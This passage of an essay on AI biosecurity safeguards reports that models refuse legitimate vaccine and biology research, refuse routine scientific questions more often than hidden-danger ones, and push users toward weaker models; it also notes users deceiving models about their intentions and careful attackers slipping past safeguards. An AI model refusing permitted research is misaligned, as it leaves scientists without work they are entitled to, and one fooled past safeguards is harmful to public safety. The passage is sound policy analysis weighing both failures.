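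*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes first-hand how safeguards restricted legitimate work on vaccine design. Its author asks whether a model could recognise good intentions. Users could easily deceive a model that relied on their stated intentions, so checking who the user is, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2, looks more promising. But the people in Anthropic's five misuse cases were scientists too, so credentials alone are not enough.

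Restrictions can also push users towards other developers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a software company said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If those users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the precaution has the same effect as HSE's ban on the solvent.

Some refusals appear to obstruct a lot of useful work while providing very little protection. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces a test of how well AI agents recognise biological risk, and says that models' readiness to refuse disrupts legitimate research. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a hidden danger. LatchBio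 makes software for biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals. It also could not tell which layer of each company's safeguards produced these results.

If the finding is right, those safeguards were both too strict for ordinary scientists and too lax to stop a careful attacker. Assuming a milder worst case would make them less of an obstacle to scientists, but also to attackers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that scores models both on refusing dangerous requests and on answering safe ones. A regulator who required both scores could see how often a precaution blocked safe requests and whether it stopped the dangerous ones.
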